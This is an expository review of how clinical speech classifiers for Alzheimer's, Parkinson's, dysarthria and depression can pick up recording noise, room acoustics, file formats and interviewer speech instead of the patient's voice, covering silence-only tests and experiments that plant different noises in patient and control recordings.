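# Testing whether clinical speech classifiers rely on recording noise instead of speech

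## How a recording can give away the diagnosis

A clinical speech classifier is a program that takes a recording of someone talking and returns a diagnosis, or the probability of one. Researchers have built them for Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, depression and dysarthria, the slurred or weak speech that follows damage to the nervous system. Speech is cheap and painless to collect, and all of these conditions can change how a person talks. But a recording also picks up the room and the microphone, and it carries traces of any later editing or processing. If these differ between patients and healthy controls, the program can return the right diagnosis without using the speech.

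A study that appeared in September 2026 shows how the problem arises in practice. Jelić, Jambrošić and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Features of Sustained Phonation for Schizophrenia Classification*, asked whether half a second of a sustained "ah" is enough to tell people with schizophrenia from healthy controls. The arrangements for access to patients obliged them to record all 41 patients in one testing room at one clinic. They recorded the 43 controls at seven other sites, in assorted rooms, offices and laboratories. They used the same laptop and microphone throughout and ran the same noise reduction on every file. Their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.887, or 0.837 when they kept the test participants out of the choice of acoustic features. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random control. Guessing gives 0.5.)

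Jelić and colleagues then tested whether the classifier relied on the room by adjusting for three properties of the recordings (overall level, low-frequency energy and a constant offset in the waveform). This lowered one version's score from 0.873 to 0.806, a drop smaller than the spread between rounds of testing. The remaining performance could come from the voice or from some feature of the room that the three measurements don't capture. They concede that they cannot separate the two with their data, because every patient with schizophrenia was recorded in one room and every control was recorded elsewhere.

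Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, describe controls recorded in a different room from patients as "a rather common scenario", and *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) makes the same observation about most Alzheimer's collections. The room can then give away the diagnosis in studies that use the sound, but not in those that use only a transcript of the words.

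### From a recording to a label

To build a classifier, researchers first record people doing a speaking task, such as describing a picture, reading words aloud, holding a vowel or answering an interviewer. They then usually cut the recordings into segments. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, used voice activity detection (VAD), software that marks which parts of a recording contain speech, to extract 4,077 segments of at most ten seconds from recordings of 156 people.

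Each piece is then converted into a row of numbers. The older method computes hand-designed acoustic features, mostly with the open-source toolkit openSMILE. Its ComParE set has 6,373 features and its compact eGeMAPS set has 88, covering pitch, loudness, small irregularities of the voice and the shape of the spectrum. Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) appear in nearly every study. The software computes them by taking the spectrum of a few hundredths of a second of sound, pooling it into bands spaced roughly according to how people hear pitch, taking logarithms, and condensing the result into a dozen or so coefficients that describe the spectrum's broad shape. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On Using the UA-Speech and TORGO Databases*, summarised twelve such coefficients over each utterance by their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, giving 48 numbers. This calculation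 does not separate the voice from background noise, such as a running fan.

Newer systems get their features from a self-supervised speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, a network trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 turns each short stretch of sound into 768 numbers, which researchers typically average over the recording. They can use the network as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further to predict the diagnosis. The network's internal representations contain a good deal of information besides the words. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise level of recordings from HuBERT's representations, using a linear fit that accounted for about 80% of the variation in noise level.

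A classifier, such as a support vector machine, a random forest or a small neural network, then maps the numbers to a label. It often has thousands of inputs and fewer than two hundred people to learn from, so it can get the training labels right in many ways.

Finally, the standard precaution when testing a classifier is a speaker-independent split, in which no speaker appears in both the training and the test data. Schu and colleagues trained on all speakers but one, counted the classifier's prediction for each of the remaining speaker's utterances as a vote, and repeated this for every speaker. In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), a random forest using voice features scored well when recordings of the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. It failed to recognise the disease when each person's recordings were kept in only one of the two, because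 it had been recognising people instead. Background conditions may have helped it do so, since they differed between participants but stayed much the same for each one.

### The corpora

Most published results come from a handful of collections.

| Corpus | Condition | Speakers | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | Alzheimer's disease | 208 patients, 104 controls, 85 with unknown diagnosis | Descriptions of the "Cookie Theft" picture, in English, with background noise |
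| ADReSS | Alzheimer's disease | 78 patients, 78 controls, matched for age and gender | Pitt picture descriptions after noise removal and volume normalisation |
| ADReSSo | Alzheimer's disease | 122 patients, 115 controls | Pitt picture descriptions with similar cleaning, for systems that use audio alone |
| UA-Speech | Dysarthria (cerebral palsy) | 15 patients, 13 controls | 721 English utterances per speaker, from a seven-channel microphone array |
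| TORGO | Dysarthria (cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) | 7 patients, 7 or 8 controls (published counts differ) | Read and prompted English speech |
| PC-GITA | Parkinson's disease | 50 patients, 50 controls | Clean Spanish recordings |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 66 with depression, 209 without, in the extended version | English interviews with a human or a virtual agent |

Pitt, part of the shared archive DementiaBank, is the largest public collection for Alzheimer's detection. ADReSS and ADReSSo are datasets from two public competitions. *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021) set a baseline accuracy of 78.87% on ADReSSo, whose fixed split of 166 training and 71 test speakers lets later studies compare their results directly. UA-Speech and TORGO were made to improve speech recognition, where, as Schu and colleagues point out, a mixture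 of rooms and set-ups can be an advantage. The mixture became a problem when other researchers used the same recordings to detect dysarthria.

### Why a new speaker is not a new test

A speaker-independent split prevents a classifier from scoring well by recognising people, but not by recognising rooms. Suppose the patients were recorded in a clinic with a humming ventilator and the controls in an office without one. When one patient is held out, the classifier has never processed that voice, but it has processed the same hum in dozens of training recordings, so it correctly labels the patient. It also labels a held-out control correctly, because the hum is absent. Repeating this for every speaker gives a perfect score without using any information about the disease. A larger test set from the same clinic and office would give the same result.

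The general name for this is shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that "perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as real use. "Shortcut" can also mean the cue behind the rule, which predicts the label in a dataset but has no dependable link to the disease. In an ordinary test, the researcher splits one dataset at random, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Both the intended rule and the shortcut do well on such a test, so a good score doesn't show which one the classifier uses. The shortcut fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data, with the cue missing or moved.

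A pneumonia detector for chest X-rays did well at several hospitals but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Speech researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that people believed could do arithmetic. Investigators found that the horse was responding to cues its trainer unknowingly gave through body language. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) applied the term to the Pitt corpus in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*.

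### Speech plus noise

Measuring the problem takes a little notation. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, write a recording as

y = s + n

where s is the clean speech at each instant and n is the noise that the microphone picked up with it. The power of a signal is the average of its squared samples. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares two powers on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

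SNR = 10 × log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

At 20 dB the logarithm is 2, so the speech has 10², or 100, times the power of the noise. At 40 dB it has 10⁴, or 10,000, times the power. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the speech waveform is about 10 times the size of the noise waveform at 20 dB and 100 times at 40 dB. Most listeners would call a 40 dB recording clean. Zero dB means equal power, and a negative value means the noise has more power than the speech.

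In a real recording only y is available, so Amiri and Kodrasi measure the noise in the non-speech segments, where the VAD detects no speech. If speech and noise are uncorrelated, their powers add, so subtracting the noise power from the total power gives the speech power. For example, if the power is 1 in the pauses and 101 while the person talks, the speech has a power of 100 and the SNR is 20 dB. The method assumes that the noise during speech resembles the noise in the pauses, which is reasonable for a steady noise like ventilation but not for a sudden one like a slamming door.

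*Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (Amiri, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) defines noise disparity as a setting where the noise distribution depends on the class. The noise can differ in level or type. For example, two groups with the same SNR still have a noise disparity if one group's recordings contain refrigerator noise and the other's contain traffic noise.

Schu and colleagues estimated the SNR in two of the corpora. In UA-Speech it averaged 3.7 dB for controls and −7.6 dB for patients, and in TORGO 2.1 and −4.0 dB. The UA-Speech gap of 11.3 dB is a factor of about 13 in the power ratio. Individual utterances vary widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 11.5 to 16.1 dB, and estimating SNR without the clean speech is an unsolved problem. Some of the gap may also come from the disease, because a person with a weak voice produces less speech power in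 front of the same noise.

The additive model suits noise from a fan, a computer or a road outside, but it doesn't fit many other effects that mark a recording. A microphone's frequency response strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, in the voice as much as in the background. A telephone line has a more drastic effect, passing only about 0.3 to 3.4 kHz, as *Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks Identify Parkinson's Disease from Spectrogram Images* notes in discussing voice messages from patients. Reverberation consists of delayed copies of the speech itself, so adding an independent noise signal can't reproduce it. Engineers instead model it by convolution, which filters the speech through the room's response. Compression formats such as mp3 discard detail according to what else is sounding at that moment. Automatic gain control turns the volume up when the speaker falls silent,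 so the same fan gets louder in the recording each time a patient hesitates.

A fixed volume setting changes every loudness feature but not the SNR, because it multiplies speech and noise equally. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) found that loudness was the most influential eGeMAPS feature for a dysarthria classifier on TORGO. Loudness depends on the gain and the distance to the microphone as well as on the speaker. In the ADReSSo training data, Kopar and colleagues found no significant difference in SNR between patients and controls but a clear one in a measure of reverberation, so checking only the noise level would have missed this difference.

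### What ties the noise to the label

Recording noise can give away the diagnosis when the two are correlated. Noise that is the same for everyone makes classification harder but carries no information about the diagnosis. The correlation can arise in several ways.

The most obvious giveaway is the recording site. To test how audible the site is, Jouaiti and Ma used UCLASS, an archive of recordings of people who stutter, some made in a clinic and others at University College London. The archive has no healthy speakers, so they trained classifiers to identify the recording setting instead of a condition. The best classifier reached an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, of 0.85 out of 1 on the full recordings. Two rooms in the same building can also sound different, though the difference is smaller.

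Recording devices differ too, especially when patients record themselves. *Comparator Loss* (2025) describes a health-monitoring service whose users record themselves through a web platform, wherever they are. The company's researchers added healthy volunteers recorded under more controlled conditions, and they warn that a model may partly learn the difference in conditions. Here the controls have the cleaner recordings, as in UA-Speech. Amiri and Kodrasi suggest that in newer collections the patients may have the cleaner recordings, because teams now take more care with them. A classifier can use a difference in either direction, as long as it is consistent.

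If a team records its patients in one year and its controls in the next, the recordings may give away the diagnosis because the team replaced the recorder or moved offices in between.

The interviewer's side of the recording can also give away the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the participants' speech in Pitt and tested it on only the interviewers' voices. It still assigned the right diagnosis to 83.1% of the participants. The same experiment on a Mandarin collection gave 64.1%. Interviewers may well talk differently to someone with dementia, but they are also recorded in the same room with the same background noise, so either could explain the result.

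Finally, processing the files can create differences between patients and controls even when every file gets the same treatment, because the effect of noise reduction depends on the noise in each recording. Jelić and colleagues compared raw and processed versions of their recordings and found that identical processing had lowered the harmonic-to-noise ratio, a measure of voice quality, more in patients than in controls. That ratio was among the classifier's most important features. Cleaning can also affect whether a result carries over to other recordings. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained on curated datasets derived from Pitt may do well within their own dataset but lose robustness outside it.

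### Four claims about a classifier and noise

The claim that a classifier "is using the noise" can mean at least four things, and people often offer evidence for one as evidence for another.

Recordings contain *label information* when some part or aspect of them predicts the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues trained a model on only the pauses in the Pitt recordings, and it predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly. A model trained on the whole recordings could still, in principle, rely only on the speech.

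A type of model is *susceptible* if it learns an artefact when the training data tie that artefact to the label. Amiri and Kodrasi added different noises to the clean recordings of PC-GITA, for example kitchen noise to the healthy speakers and living-room noise to the patients. A standard network learned to tell the noises apart. This shows that such a network is susceptible, but it doesn't show whether noise is tied to diagnosis in other corpora.

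*Sensitivity* means that a trained model's output changes when someone changes the artefact. Kopar and colleagues added noise to ADReSSo recordings and ran them through a trained classifier with fixed parameters. In one condition, 51% of its labels changed. But loud noise also masks the voice, so even a classifier that had never learned to use noise as a cue might change its labels.

*Reliance*, the claim most readers have in mind, means that the trained model's accuracy depends on the link between the artefact and the label. Showing this requires breaking the link without changing the speech. In the schizophrenia study, that would mean recording new controls in the patients' testing room and new patients in the offices, then running the old classifier unchanged. If it classified the controls as patients and the patients as healthy, it had been relying on the room. Jelić and colleagues had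 no such recordings, so we don't know whether their classifier relied on the room.

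## Predicting the diagnosis from the silent parts

If recording conditions reveal the diagnosis, a classifier should be able to predict it even from the parts of a recording where nobody is talking. To test this, researchers can cut the speech out of every recording, train a classifier on what remains, and check whether it can diagnose people who were not in the training data. Ferrer and colleagues note that this test can sometimes expose a link between recording conditions and diagnosis. *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs the test and flags a dataset as suspect if the class can be predicted from the non-speech regions alone better than chance.

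The same team describes the procedure in detail in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*. A voice activity detector estimates the probability of speech in each tenth of a second, and they treat everything below 0.5 as non-speech. They then compute features (MFCCs or wav2vec 2.0 representations) for each non-speech stretch separately and join the results. Separating the stretches first matters for wav2vec 2.0 because each of its vectors can draw on sound from anywhere in the input. If they ran it over the whole recording and picked out the pauses afterwards, information about the speech would leak into the "silent" vectors.

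A small neural network then scores five seconds' worth of features at a time, and the recording's score is the average of these scores. The team trains on seven eighths of the recordings, tests on the remaining eighth, and rotates until it has tested every recording. It repeats all of this with 50 random seeds and compares the resulting AUCs with chance.

A score above chance is evidence of label information outside the speech, but not of reliance on it.

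### Dysarthria

Schu and colleagues ran the test on UA-Speech and TORGO, the two dysarthria corpora where they had found that patients' recordings were much noisier than controls'. The absolute SNR values depended heavily on the estimator, but every estimator they tried showed a considerable gap between the groups. They found the pauses using forced alignment, in which a speech recogniser is given the text and locates the start and end of each word.

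Seven kinds of classifier were trained on the speech segments and again on the non-speech segments. On UA-Speech, a support vector machine with MFCCs diagnosed 81% of speakers correctly from speech and 100% from non-speech. On TORGO, a network that learns its own compressed version of the spectrogram scored 71.1% on speech and 100% on non-speech. All seven classifiers did better on non-speech than on speech for UA-Speech, as did six of the seven for TORGO.

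These percentages are shares of a small number of speakers. UA-Speech has 28, so each speaker accounts for 3.6 percentage points. Schu and colleagues list 14 speakers for TORGO, but several of their accuracies are only possible with 15, such as 73.3% with no variation between runs, which is 11 out of 15. Each speaker then accounts for 6.7 points. A program that ignored the recordings and always chose the larger group would get about 53% in either corpus, so a perfect score from the gaps is very unlikely to be luck.

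It is harder to say how much better the classifiers do on the gaps than on the speech. The average UA-Speech speaker supplied 1,323 seconds of non-speech and only 564 seconds of speech, so the classifiers had more than twice as much material to learn from in the gaps. The speech segments also contain background noise, and some of the 81% may come from it.

The gaps may still contain some speech. Aalto University's textbook chapter *Voice Activity Detection (VAD)* explains that with a high threshold, nearly everything the software marks as speech is speech, but it misses the quiet ends of words. With a low threshold, it catches those but also marks breathing and background sounds as speech. A low threshold is safer for the silence test, because any speech the software misses ends up in the "silence".

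Leftover scraps of speech could explain why classifiers did better on the gaps than on the speech, even though the scraps should be less informative than full speech. If the software misses more speech in patients, because slurred words are harder to align, the presence of scraps in the gaps would identify the patients, however little each scrap revealed about the voice. The UA-Speech and TORGO results can't rule this out. That requires recordings in which a person has marked the speech by hand, which the team behind the toolkit had for Alzheimer's disease.

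Breathing is a harder problem because the textbook chapter leaves open whether a VAD should count it as speech, and forced alignment has no word to attach it to. Dysarthria comes from poor muscle control, which affects breathing as well as articulation, so a classifier trained on the silent parts could be using a real symptom. This explanation is much less plausible for Alzheimer's disease than for dysarthria or Parkinson's disease.

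The one clear failure in Schu and colleagues' experiment was wav2vec 2.0 without fine-tuning. It scored 54.8% on UA-Speech's speech segments and 58.3% on the gaps, both close to guessing. They suggest that noise affects it less because its training data included a lot of noisy speech, but a classifier that resists noise should still do well on speech, and this one didn't. A likelier explanation is that the small classifier on top of wav2vec 2.0 hardly learned anything, because they trained it with the same very small step size they used to fine-tune the whole network. Other researchers have since predicted diagnoses from silence using unmodified wav2vec 2.0 features, including on TORGO.

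### The Pitt corpus

Liu and colleagues got the best-known result, a near-perfect one, from the pauses in Pitt. They used one recording per person and located the silences using the timestamps in the manual transcripts. They joined each person's silences, kept the first 35 seconds and fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on them. They did the same with Mandarin recordings of the same picture description task and with the two competition datasets, ADReSS and ADReSSo. For the competition datasets, they located the silences with a VAD because the timestamps don't mark silence.

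| Recordings | Accuracy on whole recordings | Accuracy on silence | Number of silence samples | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% | 260 | about 63% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 57.3% | 65 | about 59% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | 56.7% | 150 | 50% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | 61.3% | 235 | about 51% |

The last column is calculated from the sizes of the patient and control groups, assuming that the samples long enough to use had the same ratio of patients to controls.

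The Pitt result doesn't depend on a large neural network. Liu and colleagues still got 87.6% from the silences using the ComParE features and AdaBoost, a much older method. Four such classifiers scored only 49 to 56% on the Mandarin silences.

A classifier that predicts dementia from the silent parts of a recording may be using pause length rather than noise, since people with dementia hesitate more. Wang, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models*, trained a model on hour-long cognitive tests from the Framingham Heart Study. Including the silences raised its AUC by 10 to 15%, which they attributed to hesitation. If they are right, silence can contain valid evidence of the disease.

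Liu and colleagues removed most of the evidence of pause length by joining the silences and cutting every sample to 35 seconds. Some may survive, because shorter pauses need more joins to fill 35 seconds, and each join can leave an audible click or jump. But pause length can't plausibly account for the 98.9% score. The ADReSS and ADReSSo recordings come from the same picture descriptions and keep the pauses at their original lengths, yet the same method gets only about 80% from the whole recordings. The competition organisers did, however, remove steady background noise. The silence score is far lower in their versions, and it also fell when Liu and colleagues cleaned the Pitt recordings.

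The finding applies to the original Pitt recordings. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* notes that DementiaBank also distributes a noise-reduced version, and that studies often don't specify which they used. It is therefore hard to tell how far this problem applies to many published Pitt results.

Liu and colleagues describe the Mandarin silence result as almost random guessing, and it is slightly below the 59% accuracy of always naming the larger group. That comparison is uncertain because only 65 of the 293 Mandarin speakers produced a usable sample. If people with dementia pause more, those 65 probably include a larger share of patients than the full collection, and the right baseline would be unknown. The sampling error on 65 people is also about 12 points in either direction. The result rules out a leak as bad as the one in Pitt, but a modest leak could easily go unnoticed.

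### How clean is ADReSSo?

Liu and colleagues treat the 61.3% score on the ADReSSo silences as normal and use it as a benchmark for their own cleaned version of Pitt. But the groups in ADReSSo are nearly equal in size, so that score is ten percentage points better than guessing. With 235 recordings, the difference is about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The 56.7% score on ADReSS is 1.6 standard errors above guessing and could be chance.

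The cleaning also worked less well on ADReSSo than on ADReSS. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, an automatic score for background quality (higher is cleaner) averages 2.73 for the original Pitt recordings, 3.18 for ADReSSo and 3.59 for ADReSS. ADReSSo, which has more noise left in it, is also the dataset whose silences better predict the diagnosis.

*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* applies the procedure described above to the ADReSSo training recordings and reports a mean AUC of up to 0.66 from non-speech. It draws a stronger conclusion, that acoustic features should not be used on data like these at all and that researchers should work from transcripts or manual annotations unless the recording conditions were strictly controlled.

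The file format was part of the explanation. All the original recordings were mp3 files, but those of 16 of the 77 controls had a constant bit rate (a fixed amount of data per second), while those of the other controls and all the patients had a variable one. The two kinds of file have different levels of background noise, and the band between 14 and 16 kHz reliably distinguishes them. The team had resampled everything to 16 kHz, which keeps only frequencies below 8 kHz, so the classifiers never received that band. To use the difference between the file types, they would have needed some trace of it below 8 kHz.

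Bit rate alone probably doesn't explain the full AUC of 0.66. A classifier that recognised all 16 constant-rate files as controls and guessed at random for everyone else would have an AUC of (16 + 61/2) / 77, or about 0.60. The remaining gap is small but suggests at least one other cue, unless it is due to chance.

The team repeated the experiment on a Chilean collection of Spanish speakers and got a mean AUC of up to 0.75. Before the researchers removed five people to balance the sexes, 16 of the 21 patients had recordings with a sampling rate of 11,025 Hz, compared with 2 of the 18 controls. Ten controls and no patients had files in the compressed AAC format. Reducing every recording to the lowest sampling rate did not remove the differences between the recording devices. Only 34 people remained in the sample, and although the 50 random seeds show how much the score depends on how the data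 are split, they don't measure how much it would change with 34 other people.

The Spanish recordings also show that speech missed by the VAD does not explain the non-speech results, at least for this dataset. An annotator had marked where everyone spoke, counting coughs, laughs and sounds like "um" as speech. When the team used these marks instead of the VAD, the non-speech results were very similar, and slightly better on noise-reduced audio. Breathing remains a possible explanation, because the annotations evidently did not cover it.

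Both Alzheimer's datasets mostly gave higher AUCs on speech than on non-speech, the opposite of the results for UA-Speech and TORGO. The team takes this as a sign that the features contain some useful information about the disease. It also warns that a chance-level result on silence doesn't rule out reliance on recording noise. The effect of a microphone or an echoing room may be stronger while someone is talking than in the pauses. Some features, such as pitch and speaking rate, don't exist in silence, so the test can't be run on them.

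### The interviewer's voice

A VAD removes the interviewer's speech along with the participant's, so the interviewer's speech can't directly explain a good score on silence. The 83.1% that Liu and colleagues got from the interviewers' voices in Pitt, however, could come from the room or from the way interviewers talk to people with dementia.

There is good evidence that interviewers talk differently to patients than to controls. In *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues found that the number and duration of the interviewer's turns differed between the two groups in ADReSSo. They classified about 78% of the recordings correctly using only the interviewers' speech, compared with 75% to 83% using the participants' own speech, depending on the features.

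They noticed that acoustic features of the interviewers' speech worked better than the interviewers' words (77.8% against 70.6%), and suspected that the classifier was partly recognising recording conditions. That is possible, but their best acoustic features included the lengths of pauses and speech segments, pitch, energy and speaking rate, which reflect the interviewer's behaviour at least as much as the room.

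Interviewers are a source of label information in other studies too. Wang and colleagues found the interviewer's speech in the Framingham tests nearly as informative as the participant's. For depression, *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), a paper named after the corpus it examines, reports a strong bias in the interviewer's prompts and shows that models can exploit it. A prompt's wording can reveal the diagnosis, and removing noise from the recording would not change that.

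*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*, however, calls the interviewer's influence negligible. Restricting the Spanish classifiers to the participant's speech made little difference, and the team had earlier found the same on ADReSSo. This is compatible with the 78% above, because an interviewer's voice can predict the diagnosis by itself and still add almost nothing to a classifier that already has the participant's voice and the background noise.

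For Pitt, the 83.1% is best treated as supporting evidence. The model was trained only on participants, who behave quite differently from interviewers, so a shared background is a good explanation for why it also worked on interviewers. The silence result is more direct evidence that the background contains label information.

### Five corpora at once

Jouaiti and Ma tested how widespread the problem is using DAIC-WOZ, TORGO, the stuttering archive UCLASS and two Parkinson's collections, Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL. Neurovoz has 54 patients and 58 controls speaking Castilian Spanish. According to its protocol, they were all recorded in the same conditions with the same equipment. MDVR-KCL has 16 patients and 21 controls, recorded in English on a smartphone. For each corpus, Jouaiti and Ma trained the same type of classifier on about 80% of the speakers and tested it on the rest.

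Their abstract concludes: "Across all datasets, silence-only classification frequently matched or exceeded full-audio performance". The table gives their scores on the unprocessed audio, first for the whole recording and then for the silence alone.

| Corpus | ComParE features | eGeMAPS features | wav2vec 2.0 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
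| Neurovoz | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.74 / 0.46 |
| UCLASS (recording site) | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.89 |

Silence matches or beats the whole recording in 8 of the 15 comparisons. Three of those are for UCLASS, where the classifier was predicting the recording site. It's no surprise that silence reveals the site, and a site is not a diagnosis. That leaves 5 comparisons out of 12, all from TORGO and DAIC-WOZ. (Denoising raised some of the silence scores and lowered others.)

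MDVR-KCL clearly doesn't fit the summary. Classifiers scored 0.52, 0.59 and 0.46 on the silent parts, where chance is about 0.50, and between 0.74 and 0.87 on the whole recordings. This is the pattern expected of a classifier that uses speech, but the test set contained only about seven people, so it isn't strong evidence that the corpus is clean.

The DAIC-WOZ scores look respectable until one works out what a program could score by always answering "not depressed". The scores are weighted F1 scores: the researchers compute F1 separately for each class and average the two in proportion to class size. If a fraction p of the participants are not depressed, the constant answer has a precision of p and a recall of 1 for that class, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For the depressed class the F1 is zero. The weighted average is therefore

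weighted F1 = p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p)

In the whole corpus, 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, so p is 0.76 and the constant answer scores 0.66. Two of the three silence scores are 0.66 and 0.67. The third, 0.74, is better, but the test set had only about 55 people, and the baseline depends on how many of them were depressed. If 80% were not, the constant answer would score 0.71. So for DAIC-WOZ, the classifier does as well on silence as on the whole recording partly because it wasn't learning much from either.

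The TORGO scores are high, but they come from a fifth of 15 speakers, which is three people. Scoring three people once each can't give a result like 0.82, so Jouaiti and Ma must have scored individual recordings, and each speaker contributed many. A classifier tends to get recordings of one person in one room all right or all wrong. A program that tossed a coin once for each speaker, and gave all that speaker's recordings the same label, would get a perfect score one time in eight. Schu and colleagues' result is better evidence of label information in TORGO's gaps, because they tested every speaker in turn.

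Neurovoz is the most puzzling of the five. Silence scored between 0.65 and 0.71, well above guessing and often close to the score for the whole recording, even though the protocol describes identical conditions for everyone. Perhaps the conditions were less uniform than the protocol suggests, but missed speech and breathing are also most plausible as explanations in this corpus. Jouaiti and Ma set their VAD threshold at 0.8, compared with 0.5 in the Spanish study, so more quiet speech would have been counted as silence. Neurovoz recordings also tend to begin with the voice, and only 10% have no detected speech in the first second, so much of their "silence" may be the sound at the edges of words.

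Jouaiti and Ma ran a related test using only the first second of each recording. In TORGO and DAIC-WOZ, about 85% of these openings contained no detected speech, and in many of the remaining DAIC-WOZ openings the voice was the experimenter's. On DAIC-WOZ, classifiers given only the first second scored the same as those given the whole interview with all three sets of features (0.66, 0.75 and 0.74). On TORGO, they scored higher with one set, the same with another and lower with the third. Classifiers trained on first seconds and tested on whole recordings scored 0.73 on TORGO and 0.75 on DAIC-WOZ. The problems of having three test speakers and a high constant-guess score apply here too. In Neurovoz, the first second usually contains speech, so a classifier could score well there without using noise.

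They are more cautious when discussing their study's limits than in the abstract. They write that they have not shown that all of the performance comes from confounding factors, and that they have not identified the cues. Their results support a fairly strong claim about recording sites in UCLASS, add some support for the existing worry about TORGO, and leave the question open for depression and Parkinson's disease.

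### When the classifier has the speech as well

Schu and colleagues also trained their classifiers on complete utterances, which contain both the speech and the gaps. On UA-Speech, the support vector machine with MFCCs scored 100%, the same as on the gaps alone, compared with 81% on the speech alone. The obvious interpretation is that the extra accuracy came from the background.

The same method gave quite different results on TORGO, scoring 60.0% on speech, 88.9% on the gaps and 57.8% on the complete utterances. The complete utterances still contained the gaps and all their label information, but the classifier did no better on them than on speech alone. This may be because the same 48 features describe both the voice and the background, so differences between voices can hide a difference in the background. With 15 speakers the percentages are rough, but the drop from 88.9% to 57.8% is equivalent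 to nearly five speakers. A high score on silence therefore doesn't show how a classifier will treat the same noise when speech is present.

Even a classifier trained on Pitt, the most extreme case, can work on another collection. *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* trained a classifier on the original, noisy Pitt recordings and tested it on Lu, a separate English collection with the same picture task but different participants and recording conditions. Its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for patients and controls, was 0.74 on 56 recordings. A classifier that had learned only Pitt's background noise should have scored about 0.5, unless the noise in Lu happened to be linked to the diagnosis in the same way.

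This classifier kept the pretrained speech network fixed and learned only how to combine its layers and classify the result, whereas Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the network itself, which gave their model more freedom to adapt to the noise. Their 97.2% on whole recordings may be due largely to the background, or the model may have learned something about the speech as well. Running their model on Lu would help to tell which.

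## Adding different noise to patients and controls before training

In a corpus such as Pitt or TORGO, the voice and the background noise are recorded together, and no noise-free copy exists. Researchers can predict the diagnosis from the pauses, but they can't test a trained classifier on the same voices in a different room to see whether its answers change. To make a similar test possible, experimenters start with clean speech, add one noise to the patients' recordings and another to the controls', then train a classifier. Because they created the link between noise and diagnosis, they know what it is and can remove it at test time by using the original files. The speech is identical in both versions, so any change in accuracy comes from the change in noise.

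The mixing takes one multiplication. To reach a chosen SNR, the experimenter multiplies the noise by

a = 10^(−SNR/20) × √(speech power / noise power)

and adds it to the speech. If the two start with equal power, a is 0.1 for 20 dB and 0.01 for 40 dB. The formula uses the power of each person's own speech, so a patient with a weak voice gets weaker noise. This avoids a problem in UA-Speech, where a weak voice could lower the SNR without any difference in the room.

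### Kitchens and living rooms

Amiri and Kodrasi ran this experiment on PC-GITA, which has 50 Parkinson's patients and 50 controls, with 25 men and 25 women in each group. They took noise from DEMAND, a public collection of recordings of everyday places, and grouped it into three pairs: a kitchen and a living room, a park and a river, and an office and a meeting. In each run, they added one noise from a pair to all the controls' recordings and the other to all the patients' recordings.

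They also varied the noise level. In two settings, all recordings had the same SNR (20 dB in one, 40 dB in the other), so only the type of noise differed between the groups. In the third, the controls' recordings had an SNR of 20 dB and the patients' had 40 dB.

They trained two kinds of classifier. One was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for local patterns in the spectrogram of half a second of sound. The other passed each utterance through wav2vec 2.0, a large network that they kept frozen, training only two small layers on top of it. They held out ten speakers at a time until they had tested all 100, and repeated this with five random seeds. They tested each network on the held-out speakers twice, once with the planted noise and once without it.

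| SNR in training | Classifier | Tested with the same noise | Tested without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB for everyone | CNN | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 54.1 ± 5.8% |
| 20 dB for everyone | wav2vec 2.0 | 98.1 ± 0.6% | 70.3 ± 4.6% |
| 40 dB for everyone | CNN | 84.8 ± 1.7% | 77.2 ± 2.3% |
| 40 dB for everyone | wav2vec 2.0 | 82.9 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.6% |
| 20 dB controls, 40 dB patients | CNN | 99.5 ± 0.5% | 51.3 ± 1.9% |
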